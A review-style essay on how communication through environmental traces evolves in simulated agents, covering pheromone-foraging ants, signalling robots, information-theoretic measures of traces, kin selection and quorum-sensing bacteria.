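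That argument has a gap, because a small private advantage also becomes more decisive in a larger team. If the ants contributed independently, with normally distributed luck, a 70% chance of winning with one ant a side would become 88% with five and 99.8% with thirty. Kawamura's stronger evidence is that ants which had not yet found food moved towards pheromone that teammates had left there. A team whose ants could smell only their own marks would have separated the two explanations. (Researchers later made such questions easier to measure with evolved automata that pass information through a box.)

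When Kawamura played the two systems against each other, the winner depended on team size. Repulsion won in small teams, the two were about even at 80 ants each, and attraction was clearly stronger above 120. With more ants, attraction brings more ants to help with each find, but indiscriminate marking covers the grid until no useful gradient is left.

### Evolved programs and a second pheromone

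Other researchers evolved programs instead of neural networks. In *Emergence of a Multi-Agent Architecture and New Tactics*, Bennett (1996) did this for a foraging colony that could use pheromone. According to Kawamura's summary, one evolved routine made an ant wander until it found food or pheromone, then wait beside it until the food was gone or the pheromone had decayed. Bennett reported that cooperation emerged within the colony.

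In *Learning Ant Foraging Behaviors*, Liviu Panait and Sean Luke (2004) evolved programs for 50 ants that had no compass and used only pheromone to find both the food and the nest. One part of the program governed depositing and another chose the ant's behaviour. Evolution could therefore improve one part without necessarily disturbing the other, which is harder in a network where the same hidden neurons affect both.

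Each part was a tree whose leaves supplied information about the ant's surroundings and whose branches combined that information into a decision. Evolution swapped branches between trees, following rules about which pieces could fit together. *Evolving Foraging Behaviors*, a companion paper, reports experiments with 50 to 500 ants and ten runs of each approach. It presents the work as a proof of concept and contrasts it with earlier systems that mostly evolved only movement and gave ants a ready-made way home.

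Vaughan credits Panait and Luke with being the first to evolve pheromone foraging in ants, but this is true only under a narrow definition. Bennett's programs came eight years earlier, and by 1999 Ohuchi's group had evolved agents that both deposited pheromone and responded to it, though they pushed food instead of carrying it home.

Panait and Luke's better-known design, in *A Pheromone-Based Utility Model*, uses hand-written rules rather than evolved ones. Its ants lay two pheromones, one leading to the nest and one to food. An ant looking for food follows the food pheromone while laying the nest pheromone. Once it picks up food, it does the reverse. About one move in ten is random, so that the ants keep exploring.

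The ant does not simply add a fixed amount at each step. It sets the pheromone level U in its current cell by the rule

U(cell) = R(cell) + γ × (highest U among the neighbouring cells)

where R is a reward given only at the nest or the food, and γ is a fraction below 1. If the nest's level is 100 and γ is 0.9, cells one, two and three steps away get 90, 81 and 73. The nest pheromone therefore always rises towards the nest, and the food pheromone towards the food. This avoids the problem with equal deposits, which leave a fresh food trail strongest at the wrong end.

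The hand-made ants found routes around obstacles, followed a moving food source and made tours of up to five stops. But when food circled the nest, they were slow to switch from a bent path around an obstacle to a straighter one that had become available, because evaporation and diffusion had made the straight path look longer than it was.

Vaughan later tried a hand-written forager with one pheromone, and his results suggest why the second pheromone matters. Without a compass, ants that had found food wandered, laying pheromone everywhere, which drew other ants in the wrong direction.

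### Networks that avoid slow roads

In 2006 the problem moved from ants to traffic. Zanlungo and Arita, in *Evolutionary simulation of an agent based mobility system using indirect communication*, put 4,000 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 sites representing a town. Each agent had to travel from a random starting point to a random goal. At each step, its chance of being able to act was

p = w / n^j

where w is the width of the site, n is the number of agents on it and j sets how badly crowding slows them. Wide roads had a width of 1 and narrow ones 0.05.

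The network had six inputs: the distance to the goal in each of two directions, and the difference in pheromone between the agent's site and each of its four neighbours. The inputs fed a hidden layer, and the five outputs represented the four moves and resting. The agent took the action with the highest output. Evolution set the weights and chose among networks with 5 to 14 hidden neurons.

Agents automatically dropped 0.1 units for each step they had to wait, rather than deciding when to deposit. With no crowding effect, an agent on a narrow site waits an average of 19 steps before it can act, so it leaves an average of 1.9 units there, and it leaves nothing on a wide road. The marks therefore indicated slow places from the first generation, and only the agents' response to them had to evolve.

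Fitness was the distance between start and goal divided by the travel time, averaged over 20 trips. An agent that failed to arrive scored zero for that trip. With no traffic jams, networks that evolved without pheromone reached a fitness of 0.064 by heading straight for the goal. Networks that evolved with pheromone reached 0.202 by moving to a wide road, following it and leaving it near the goal. Because the control networks were themselves evolved without pheromone, this comparison is good evidence that the pheromone helped.

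The trials with traffic jams gave more mixed results. Zanlungo and Arita ran them on a grid where every site was wide. They compared the evolved agents with agents that went straight to their goals, then stopped the evolved agents from depositing.

| Effect of crowding | Straight to the goal | Evolved with pheromone | Same networks, no depositing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (j = 1) | 0.292 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
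| Severe (j = 2) | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.030 |

Under mild crowding, the pheromone had contributed nothing. The agents had instead evolved to all go round in the same direction, clockwise in this case, so they met fewer agents coming the other way. Under severe crowding, most of the gain disappeared without the pheromone. Anyone who looked only at the evolved agents' scores would have credited the pheromone in both cases.

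In the last experiment only the wide roads could jam, and the best average fitness was 0.092. It fell to 0.060 when Zanlungo and Arita filled the town with copies of a single network. The evolved population probably did better because its members behaved differently and so spread out over the roads.

### Better scaffolding or better evolution?

The designs gave evolution very different amounts of help.

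| System | Controller | Depositing | Finding the nest or goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntFarm | Neural network | Open to evolution | Compass | No cooperative foraging |
| Ants War (Kawamura) | Neural network | Evolved | Direction of pushing built in | Attractive and repulsive markers |
| Panait and Luke, 2004 | Evolved program | Evolved | Pheromone only | Successful foraging |
| Panait and Luke, two pheromones | Hand-made rules | Written by hand | Nest pheromone | Trails, detours and tours |
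| Zanlungo and Arita | Neural network | Automatic | Distance to goal | About three times the fitness without jams |

Among the neural networks, scaffolding (the help built into the task and the agents) explains the successes better than improvements in the evolutionary method. Zanlungo and Arita avoided the start-up problem by making deposits automatic and informative. Ohuchi's group did evolve depositing, but with a simpler method than AntFarm's. It used a pool of 20 networks, fixed wiring and a rule that winners survive. These results, and those of later neural colonies that learned to use pheromone with fixed wiring, count against Vaughan's suggestion that evolution needed control over network size.

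Giving ants more help did not always improve results. AntFarm's ants had a compass but failed to cooperate, while Panait and Luke's evolved programs succeeded without one. A compass helps an ant get home, but does not give it a reason to deposit or follow pheromone. Kawamura's ants had a reason because their food was heavy, and an ant that found some needed others to help push it.

Panait and Luke's success is harder to attribute to one cause, because they changed the controller, the method of evolution and how the ants found their way home all at once. To settle the matter for AntFarm, an experimenter would have to keep its networks and genetic algorithm and change only the task, for instance by making the food too heavy for one ant.

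## Measuring what a trace communicates, 2001 to 2007

Kawamura inferred that his ants communicated from how often teams with pheromone won, but some of their advantage could have come from ants following their own marks. His results also left open how much information passed between the ants, and whether every useful trace should count as a message.

### Influence or message

On the broad view, any influence through the environment counts as communication. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) even describes what people leave behind in blogs and forums as indirect communication.

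Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems*, defines a trace just as broadly, as any visible feature that an action leaves in a shared medium, for whatever reason, and that can affect a later observation. If an ant takes the last food from a cell and the next ant finds the cell empty and moves on, the empty cell is a trace.

In work published between 2004 and 2009, Luca Tummolini and Cristiano Castelfranchi, cognitive scientists in Rome, developed a stricter view, holding that a trace communicates only if it has acquired the function of informing. *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS* (Omicini, Ricci and colleagues, 2004), an early statement of this view, gives the example of a prey animal running from a predator. The prey's movements show the predator where it is, but the prey does not run to inform the predator, so it is not communicating.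 The paper calls the usual definition of stigmergy "too broad" because it cannot separate such cases from communication.

Omicini and colleagues accept that selection, learning or a designer can give a simple, insect-like agent's behaviour the function of informing others, even if the agent does not intend to inform them. They also describe a sergeant who crosses a minefield and tells his soldiers to walk in his footprints. All his footprints are consequences of his steps, but those he makes after telling the soldiers are also messages, although they look exactly like the earlier ones.

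They say that real stigmergic communication uses ordinary practical actions, such as nest building, that have gained a second function. Taken literally, this excludes experiments in which agents drop markers that have no other use, yet the same paper gives ant pheromones as an example of stigmergy. The requirement of an acquired function is easier to apply. It corresponds closely to the difference between a cue and a signal, although Smit's definition of a signal also requires the response to have evolved.

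*Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination* (Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi, 2009) applied the distinction to evolved neural networks. The simulated agents lived among safe fruits that raised their fitness and poisonous ones that lowered it, and their behavior left traces. The simulations progress from agents that search individually to agents that adjust to others' traces, and then to agents that also act in order to send a message about the fruit. Only the last kind communicates in the strict sense. An observer who watched only the agents reading the traces could miss the change to communication, which happens in the agents that leave them.

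### Two robots without a channel

The strict view is harder to apply when one movement serves several purposes, as in an experiment by Matt Quinn. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001), Quinn objected that earlier simulations gave agents ready-made signals and sensors that detected only those signals. Such models could not explain why a signal or a response to it existed before communication did.

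Quinn's examples included the ant game from Ohuchi's group. The objection only partly applies to that game, because even a lone ant benefited from its own pheromone, so depositing it could have been useful before any teammate responded.

Quinn argued that in nature, either the signal or the response probably first existed for another reason. For example, male water mites of the species *Neumania papillator* court females by shaking their legs. The vibrations may trigger a response that females already used to locate prey.

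Quinn worked with pairs of simulated Khepera robots, small cylinders that each had two motor-driven wheels and eight infrared sensors with a range of just under 5 cm. A robot could sense how close its partner was, but not which way its partner was facing. Each pair had ten seconds to move 25 cm from its starting position without colliding or losing contact. Evolution set the weights, thresholds, size and wiring of the robots' neural networks. Each robot went through 90 trials with different partners, and both members of a pair received the same score. After 2,000 generations, 27 of the 30 runs had produced successful robots.

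In the run that Quinn analysed most closely, both robots begin by turning anticlockwise. The first to line up with its partner moves in close and rocks back and forth. Once the second robot has lined up too, it reverses away and the first follows. The roles depend on how each robot's network responds to its sensors. As a robot turns, a sensor near its left wheel detects the partner first. If the partner is close enough to saturate this sensor for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses and leads. Otherwise, one of its front sensors detects the partner, and the robot moves forward and ends up following.

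Early in the run, the robots drove in a straight line. Between generations 50 and 100 they evolved ways to avoid collisions, which left some pairs stuck face to face. By generation 110, some robots had begun to back away when a partner stayed close for long enough. The partner, no longer blocked, drove forward again and so followed. Two habits that had evolved for other reasons made backing away useful immediately. Robots then evolved behaviour that made them more likely to trigger this response in a partner, although the full routine took about another 1,000 generations to evolve.

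Arranz, Noble and Silverman (2011), in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated the experiment with different sensors and with if-then rules instead of neural networks. A similar routine evolved, but they judged it "at best a borderline case" of signalling. Their test, taken from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, requires a producer and a consumer that have both evolved to use a sign, and a rule that links differences in the sign to differences in the world.

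They illustrate the test with a driver picking up a friend. If the driver circles the block until the friend appears, the friend can learn to go outside when the car passes. This coordinates the two, but it is not communication, because the driver circles only to check whether the friend is there. Honking three times to bring the friend out would be communication.

Arranz and colleagues also looked for exaggeration, since a movement that becomes a signal often becomes more pronounced. They tried 18 combinations of sensor noise and internal memory, with 30 runs of each. In a few runs, robots with memory rocked two steps each way instead of one, but the researchers found no general trend, and these runs were not among the highest-scoring.

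The lack of exaggeration is only weak evidence against signalling, because a larger movement brings no benefit if the partner already responds correctly, and many of these robots were performing almost perfectly. In Quinn's run, robots evolved ways to trigger their partners' response, which supports calling the approach a signal. However, moving close also helped the pair stay in contact, so informing the partner may not have been the main reason it evolved. The rocking leaves no trace and would be direct signalling, but dropping a marker can likewise have several benefits.

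### Counting bits

Information theory offers a way to measure what passes between agents without first settling its purpose. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable X, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value x. If an agent is equally likely to be in any of four internal states, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state.

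Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the agent leaves a mark in states 1 and 2 and no mark in states 3 and 4. A reader who checks for the mark is left with two equally likely states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The mark therefore carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

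If the mark gave the wrong pair one time in ten, it would carry 0.53 bits, and if it were wrong half the time, it would carry nothing. If it were always wrong, it would carry 1 bit again, because a reader could reverse it. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities, not on what the marks or states mean.

Mutual information between two variables can be positive even when neither affects the other. Two ants that both go home at dusk will behave alike without exchanging information. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004), in *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, avoided this problem by setting an agent's starting memory at random, independently of everything else in the simulation. Any later variable that depended on this memory must then have received information from it.

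### Memory stored as a position

Klyubin and colleagues use an airline cockpit as an example of storing information in the environment. Long before landing, a pilot may work out the right flap settings for different speeds and set markers on the airspeed indicator, so that the crew can read the settings quickly later. The researchers' first experiment tested whether a much simpler agent could evolve to do something similar.

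The agent moved one cell at a time on an endless grid. A source at the centre gave off a signal that weakened with distance. The agent's only sensor indicated which of the four neighbouring cells had the strongest signal, with ties broken at random.

The controller was a finite automaton, a table that gives a move and a new internal state for every combination of current state and sensor reading. With four states and four readings, the table has 16 entries. Each entry can be any of 16 combinations of move and next state, so there are 16¹⁶ possible tables, or about 18 billion billion.

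The search began with five random tables. In each generation, the five best survived and each produced five mutated copies. The program skipped tables it had already tested. The search ran for 1,000 generations, and the experimenters repeated it at least five times.

Each trial began with the agent at the source in a random state. At step 15 the program erased the agent's memory by setting it to state 1, so only the agent's position could carry information about its starting state past that point. The score was the mutual information between the agent's starting state and its state at step 30. A perfect score was 1 bit for an automaton with two states, 2 bits for four and about 3.7 bits for thirteen.

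Automata with 2 to 13 states evolved to use their position in this way. In a simplified version, the agent walks north if it starts in one state and east if it starts in another. After the erasure, its sensor points back towards the source, so it reads south in the first case and west in the second. The agent can use that reading to return to a state that matches the original one.

The task is harder than it seems. The automaton has no clock and no sensor that registers the erasure, so the same table has to store the information and later recover it. State 1 is also one of the possible starting states, so the agent must act on it both when storing and when recovering.

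Klyubin and colleagues call this stigmergy with oneself and compare it to sleeping in a particular room as a reminder of what to do the next morning. This stretches the usual definition, since the agent changes only its own position on the grid. It resembles external memory, but leaves no mark that another agent could find.

### A sender, a box and a receiver

The second experiment used two agents and a box, at the centre of the grid, that one agent could move and the other could detect. An agent that walked into the box pushed it one cell in the direction of travel. The box gave off the same kind of signal as the source, and the two signals added together. Neither agent had a sensor just for the box.

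A sender began in a random state and had 15 steps in which to act. The program then removed it and placed a receiver at the source, in state 1. After another 15 steps, the program measured how much the receiver's state revealed about the sender's starting state. Because the two were never present together, any information had to pass through the position of the box. Sender and receiver evolved as a pair and received a single score.

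When the sender started anywhere in an 11 by 11 square around the source, no evolved pair passed more than 1 bit, even though the automata had up to 11 states. Pairs passed more information when the sender always started at the source. Nearly all the senders used similar codes. Depending on its starting state, a sender either left the box at the centre or pushed it north, south, east or west in a straight line. These five outcomes can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, unless the distance of the push also conveys information.

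Time and direction probably both limited the senders that started in different places. An agent starting in a corner of the square needs 10 of the 15 steps to reach the centre. It also has to be south of the box to push it north, so its starting place affects where it can easily push the box. A sender that always starts in the same place can instead use the directions to encode its state.

### Information that nobody selected for

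Receivers sometimes gained information about where the sender had started, but the score counted only what they recovered about the sender's starting memory.

Suppose a sender in state 1 leaves the box alone, while a sender in state 2 walks into the box and pushes it north if the sender came from the south, or south if it came from the north. A receiver can recover the sender's state just by finding out whether the box has moved. But if the receiver's own final state also depends on which way the box moved, that state reveals which side the sender came from.

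The receiver's memory can have room for information about both the sender's state and its starting position. Because the two are independent, the total information the receiver holds about them cannot exceed its memory's capacity. A receiver with six states can hold at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so if the sender's state takes up 1 bit, up to about 1.6 bits remain for the starting position. Selection would act against this extra information only if it interfered with the useful information about the sender's state.

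On the strict view, the position of one box is a signal of the sender's state, because selection favoured senders that revealed the state and receivers that recovered it. It is only a cue to where the sender started. In mutual information, a bit about the starting position counts as much as a bit about the state.

Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent's activity usually leaves traces that others could exploit. They suggest that this could lead to a race between leaving fewer traces and getting better at finding them. The sender and receiver in their own work shared a score, so no such race could arise between them. Robots with conflicting interests later evolved to hide information.

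### From a box to a fading marker

The box experiment shows that agents can pass information through an object without a sensor made for it. It is weaker evidence about how foragers come to communicate, because the score measured information flow rather than food collected.

The controllers were also small automata, not neural networks. The method does not require automata, but more complicated systems are harder to measure. With eight internal states and 121 starting cells, the sender has 968 possible starting conditions. Running each one 32 times, the smallest number that Klyubin and colleagues mention, would take about 31,000 trials. They then used at least 16 times as many samples to check that the estimates were stable. A marker field whose concentration can vary from cell to cell has far more possible states.

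The box also stays where the sender leaves it, whereas a marker fades. Suppose a marker carries 1 bit but has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step. It has a 21% chance of lasting 15 steps, so a reader that arrives then and can tell whether the marker has gone receives 0.21 bits on average. A real marker weakens gradually, so the loss would also depend on how faint a marker the reader can detect.

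### What bits show about function

When experimenters set one agent's state at random and find no mutual information between it and a second agent's later state, nothing about the first state has reached the second. This could have helped with Kawamura's ants. An experimenter could place food at random to the left or right of one ant, with its teammates out of contact, and measure how much their later movements revealed about the side. (Later researchers measured mutual information in a swarm of 1,024 clones, and studied a lone robot that used its own pheromone.)

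Positive mutual information is harder to interpret, because an agent may receive information without using it. Paredes García proves that one can treat several states of a medium as the same, without losing anything that matters to the agents' responses, exactly when each agent responds to all of them in the same way. If the marks on a grid differed in age but no ant responded differently to old and new marks, their ages would not affect behaviour, however much information they contained.

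An experimenter can find out whether agents use a signal by switching it off or scrambling it. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) did this with pairs of simulated robots that shared one evolved network. The robots had to find a patch of food they could detect only when on top of it. Each could send its partner a one-bit signal, and the partner could sense the signal's direction and strength. This is direct signalling through a ready-made channel, so Quinn's objection applies, but experimenters can test markers in the same way.

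Fitness was the share of time that the robots spent on the food. Three evolutionary runs produced three strategies with similar scores.

| Evolved strategy | Normal signal | Signal off | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal mostly when on food | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| No signalling | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Signal almost always when off food | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |

In the run where robots signalled on food, a random direction did more harm than silence, so the partners must have been acting on the direction. The collapse in the last row is harder to interpret, because a network that receives a signal almost constantly may need that input to work normally, and switching it off could disrupt the network regardless of what information the signal carries. The random-direction test is better evidence here because the signals still arrived.

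These tests show what a signal contributes once it has evolved, but not why selection first favoured it. To find out why, researchers need a record of earlier generations, as in Quinn's study, or new runs under different conditions. In one new run, Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food. They reached a score of 0.928, and by generation 90 they had stopped signalling. A signal from a robot on the food could still have indicated where the food was, but its partner already had that information from the compass.

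## Whose interests the markers serve, 2007 to 2026

The sender and receiver in the box experiment shared one score, as did the pairs of robots that Montes-Gonzalez evolved, so neither partner could lose by informing the other. But when foragers compete for food, an ant that marks the way to a pile of ten seeds spends time or energy doing so, and any ant that can smell the marks can follow them and eat the seeds.

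Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it, including those who did not help provide it. A marker field fits this description. Each forager does best if it follows other foragers' marks and leaves none of its own, but if they all do this, there are no marks to follow.

Connelly (2012), in *Ecological Effects on the Evolution of Cooperative Behaviors*, studied public goods in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Cooperators produced a substance that protected them and their neighbours from periodic killing, while cheaters benefited without producing it. Cooperators made up at least 10% of the organisms in 33 of the 43 surviving populations with spatial structure, but in only 12 of 48 well-mixed populations. Spatial structure helps because offspring stay near their parents, so most of the protection goes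 to relatives. When Connelly temporarily suspended the killing, cheaters became more common because cooperators bore the burden of producing protection that no organism needed.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when a costly act can spread through its effect on relatives. The condition is

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the individual that acts, b is the total benefit to the others and r is their relatedness to it. Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), defined r for groups of eight simulated robots as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, a randomly chosen sender is one of the seven with probability 7/8, and six of its seven possible receivers are then its clones. This gives r = 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

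The table shows the rule applied to a mark that takes 1 unit of food from its maker and gives the rest of the group 3 units in total.

| Make-up of a group of eight | r | r × b | Does marking spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different networks | 0 | 0 | No |
| Clones in sets of 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| Six clones and two others | 0.54 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Seven clones and one other | 0.75 | 2.25 | Yes |
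| Eight clones | 1 | 3 | Yes |

In the second row, a network that marks loses 1 unit and its copies gain only 0.75, so networks that don't mark outcompete it. With the same loss and benefit, marking spreads if r is above one third.

The Scientist's *Kindly robots* reports a simple case in which robots that could share or hoard food evolved to share it at the levels Hamilton's rule predicts. Relatedness need not come from descent. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, robots that learn from one another may give up some of their chances of survival to help those with whom they share information.

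The rule is harder to apply to marks than to gifts because b depends on how other agents respond, and b is zero if no agent follows marks yet.

### Lights, food and poison

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, tested how relatedness and the level of selection affect signalling. They put ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere, but a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper disc under one of them. For every 50 milliseconds it spent on a disc, a robot gained a point if the disc was under the food and lost a point if it was under the poison.

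Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but it could attract competitors. Only eight robots could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other off the food.

The controller was a neural network with no hidden neurons. Its ten inputs registered food, poison, and the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. They fed into three outputs, one for each of the robot's two tracks and one for the blue light. Evolution set the 30 connection weights, which were random at the start.

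The researchers evolved 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations. Colonies were clonal teams in half of the experiments and random mixtures of networks in the other half. The researchers varied the level of selection by copying either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and, as a control, repeated the evolution with blue lights that never worked.

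| Colony | What selection copied | Signals that evolved | Food collection compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Reliable | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Reliable | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Reliable | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading | Worse |

Either relatedness or colony selection was therefore enough for reliable signals to evolve. Among clones, a robot that loses its place at the food loses it to a genetically identical robot. Under colony selection, a robot gains nothing by outdoing its colony-mates, because selection copies either the whole colony or none of it.

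Reliable signals took two forms. In 12 of the 20 runs with clones and colony selection, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, probably because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds. Even so, none of these runs changed from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. In a colony that avoided blue light, a robot that began to light up at the food would have driven the others away from the food.

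In the two other conditions with reliable signals, robots that signalled at the poison did so only 18% or 24% of the time, compared with 82%. Four of these runs later switched to signalling at the food; a colony has less to lose by changing a weak signalling system.

The unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up when they were far from the food. Yet in 17 of the 20 runs, robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suspected that this attraction dated from early generations, when robots flashed at random and most of the light came from robots gathered at the food.

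### How robots came to hide their food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009). They again used unrelated robots and copied the best individuals. In the first experiment, the program switched each robot's light on at random half the time, so the robots could not control what they revealed. Even so, from the third generation on, blue light was brighter near the food than elsewhere, because robots that found the food stayed there. After generation 9, robots were attracted to blue light, which had become a cue.

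In the second experiment, evolution also controlled the light. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the light indicated the food's direction. The score would be about 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter of a robot's view 52% of the time and in each of the other quarters 16% of the time. It reached 0.12 at generation 16 and then fell steeply until generation 46. By then robots were flashing less, and from generation 53 on they were less likely to flash near the food than near the poison.

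Suppose eight robots are feeding and two are searching. If they all flash half the time, on average four lights are on at the food and one elsewhere. If the feeding robots flash only 12% of the time, about one light is on at the food and one elsewhere, so a searching robot learns very little from the lights.

But the robots never hid the food completely. They remained slightly attracted to blue light up to generation 500, with an average response of 0.06 compared with 0.2 in the random-light experiment. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light becomes less informative, robots respond to it less, so a robot that flashes at the food attracts fewer rivals and loses less. Selection against flashing therefore weakens until mutation restores flashing about as fast as selection removes it.

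Their direct evidence for this explanation is modest. Selection against flashing at the food was stronger when robots responded more strongly to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Differences between the robots also fit the explanation, since weak selection lets variation persist. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third were repelled by blue light.

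The two papers describe similar robots in different terms, as deceptive in 2007 and as suppressing information in 2009. Suppressing information seems the better description of the later generations, because robots should have evolved to avoid the light if it had consistently led them away from the food. Still, the 2007 colonies collected less food than controls without lights, so the signals harmed the group.

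### Between strangers and clones

The 2007 experiment compared only unrelated robots and clones. The 2011 experiment used the five levels of relatedness in the table above, with 30 runs at each level, and selection always acted on individuals. This time only six of the eight robots could feed at once.

The reliability of the light rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did the robots' performance (0.64). In another set of runs with robots blind to blue light, performance did not depend significantly on relatedness, so relatedness probably improved performance through the signals. Among unrelated robots, those that could see the light did worse than those that could not.

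Performance stopped improving once relatedness reached 0.75, so robots did not have to be full clones to benefit from reliable signals. The pattern was similar when robots lost 0.04 points for each step they spent flashing.

How often robots flashed was a poor guide to how much their signals helped. In runs with more flashing, clones performed better but unrelated robots performed worse. Similarly, an experimenter who found a grid covered in marker could not conclude that the agents were informing one another.

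### From lights to lasting marks

All these robots used direct signalling, so their light left no trace for a robot that arrived later. Some of the conclusions should still apply to markers, because they depend on who gains and who loses. Hamilton's rule, for example, has no term for how long a signal lasts. Random marking should also create a cue, as random flashing did. If eight agents at the food and one agent elsewhere each deposit marker at the same rate, the marker at the food will level off eight times as high.

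Concealment may work differently with trails than with lights. A feeding robot can switch off its light when a rival approaches, but an ant cannot take back a trail it has laid, so marking is riskier than a light for an ant that is still eating. For an ant that has finished, marking may be less risky than a light, because rivals who arrive later take nothing from it.

Misleading others may also carry a smaller penalty with markers than with lights. When flashing was penalized, a robot incurred the penalty for every step its light was on, whereas an agent incurs it only once for a false mark, which can mislead others until it fades.

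A mark can also benefit its maker directly, as when Kawamura's lone ants used their own pheromone to find food again. Sound can work similarly if agents hear their own calls. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, evolved pairs of neural-network agents to avoid a predator and examined 112 that did so perfectly. About 39% called from safe cover and 22% called when there was a threat. In roughly another 20%, the agents' calls helped regulate their own behaviour.

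In Hamilton's rule, such a private benefit reduces c. If making a mark uses 1 unit of food but saves its maker 2 units in searching, c is −1, and marking can spread even among unrelated agents. Rivals who read the mark are then using a cue. The maker would have reason to hide its marks only if those rivals took more than the 1 unit it gained from it. The robots' lights gave their senders no such benefit, so the experiments with them probably underestimate how readily competitors would leave marks.

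### Signals that make others pay

In quorum sensing, bacteria communicate through a signal molecule that accumulates and decays, much like a marker. Each cell releases the molecule, and when its concentration is high enough, cells switch on a cooperative behaviour, such as releasing enzymes that digest food outside the cell. Making the enzymes uses resources and is worthwhile only when many cells are nearby, and neighbours that release no enzymes can still absorb the food.

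Wang, Rattray and colleagues (2020), in *In silico bacteria evolve robust cooperation via complex quorum-sensing strategies*, simulated how such a system evolves. Each bacterium had a number for how much signal it produced and another for the signal concentration at which it began to cooperate, rather than a neural network. Mutation and selection acted on these numbers for 5,000 generations.

If N cells each produce signal at rate p, and the signal decays at rate u, its concentration S changes as

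dS/dt = pN − uS

and settles at pN / u. This is the same balance of deposits and losses as in a marker field, except that each group of cells has a single concentration and there is no trail to follow.

Cooperation had a net benefit only above about 50,000 cells per microlitre. In groups of clones, the bacteria evolved to start cooperating at close to that density. Strong signals and a high threshold would have achieved the same result, but signalling reduced fitness, so the bacteria evolved weak signals and a low threshold. When groups contained a few different strains, signal strength and the threshold both rose.

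| Average number of strains in a group | Signal production (10⁻⁹ μM per second) | Threshold (μM) | Density at which the strain cooperates on its own (cells per microlitre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.37 | 2.15 | 49,000 |
| About 2.1 | 9.27 | 4.63 | 50,000 |
| About 4.1 | 8.71 | 7.27 | 83,000 |

On its own, the strain in the second row behaves much like the one in the first, but the two behave differently when mixed. In a half-and-half mixture at 60,000 cells per microlitre, the signal settles at 4.09 μM, which is above the quieter strain's threshold but below the louder one's. Only the quieter strain therefore bears the burden of cooperating, while both benefit, although either strain would have cooperated alone at that density. Wang and colleagues call the louder strain's strategy coercive.

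In the third row, the threshold has risen so far that the strain often fails to cooperate even with copies of itself. Most groups at this level of mixing contain several strains, so selection rarely favours cells that work well alone. Across the simulations, honest signalling among clones gave way to manipulation, and then to simple cheating.

Cooperation lasted longer when bacteria could evolve a feedback loop in which cells that detected more signal also produced more. The loop made each cell behave more like its group, so cooperators gave less help to neighbours that contributed nothing. It also protected the population when the researchers added cheats that produced no signal and almost never cooperated.

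There is less evidence for coercion in real bacteria. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues discuss, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolved in mixed groups, but its signalling only declined. They suggest that the species' genes tie signalling to response, so a mutation that reduces the response usually reduces signalling too. Similarly, if depositing and following depend on the same hidden neurons in a neural network, a mutation that stops an agent from following may also stop it from depositing, which could rule out some forms of cheating.

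### Islands of cooperation

The strains in those simulations could not choose where to live. If agents can move, marks may help cooperators find one another. Zambonelli, Bergenti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Islands of cooperation emerge by stigmergic interactions in iterated spatial games*, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators score 3 each and two defectors score 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0.

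The agents follow hand-written rules, with no evolution or neural networks. An agent using the marker-based strategy wanders until it smells pheromone, then tends to move towards higher concentrations. It cooperates where it smells pheromone and otherwise chooses at random. It deposits pheromone whenever a partner cooperates with it, so patches of pheromone mark where agents have recently met cooperators.

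These agents shared a 91-by-91 grid with 600 others. A third of the others always defected, a third chose at random and a third copied the last move they had encountered. At each step, 2.5% of the pheromone evaporated and 20% spread to neighbouring cells. With only a few marker-users, the pheromone vanished before others could reach it. Above a critical number, marker-users formed stable islands where they cooperated with one another, and they ended up with the highest scores. With more marker-users, the islands could survive faster evaporation, just as a busier ant trail can.

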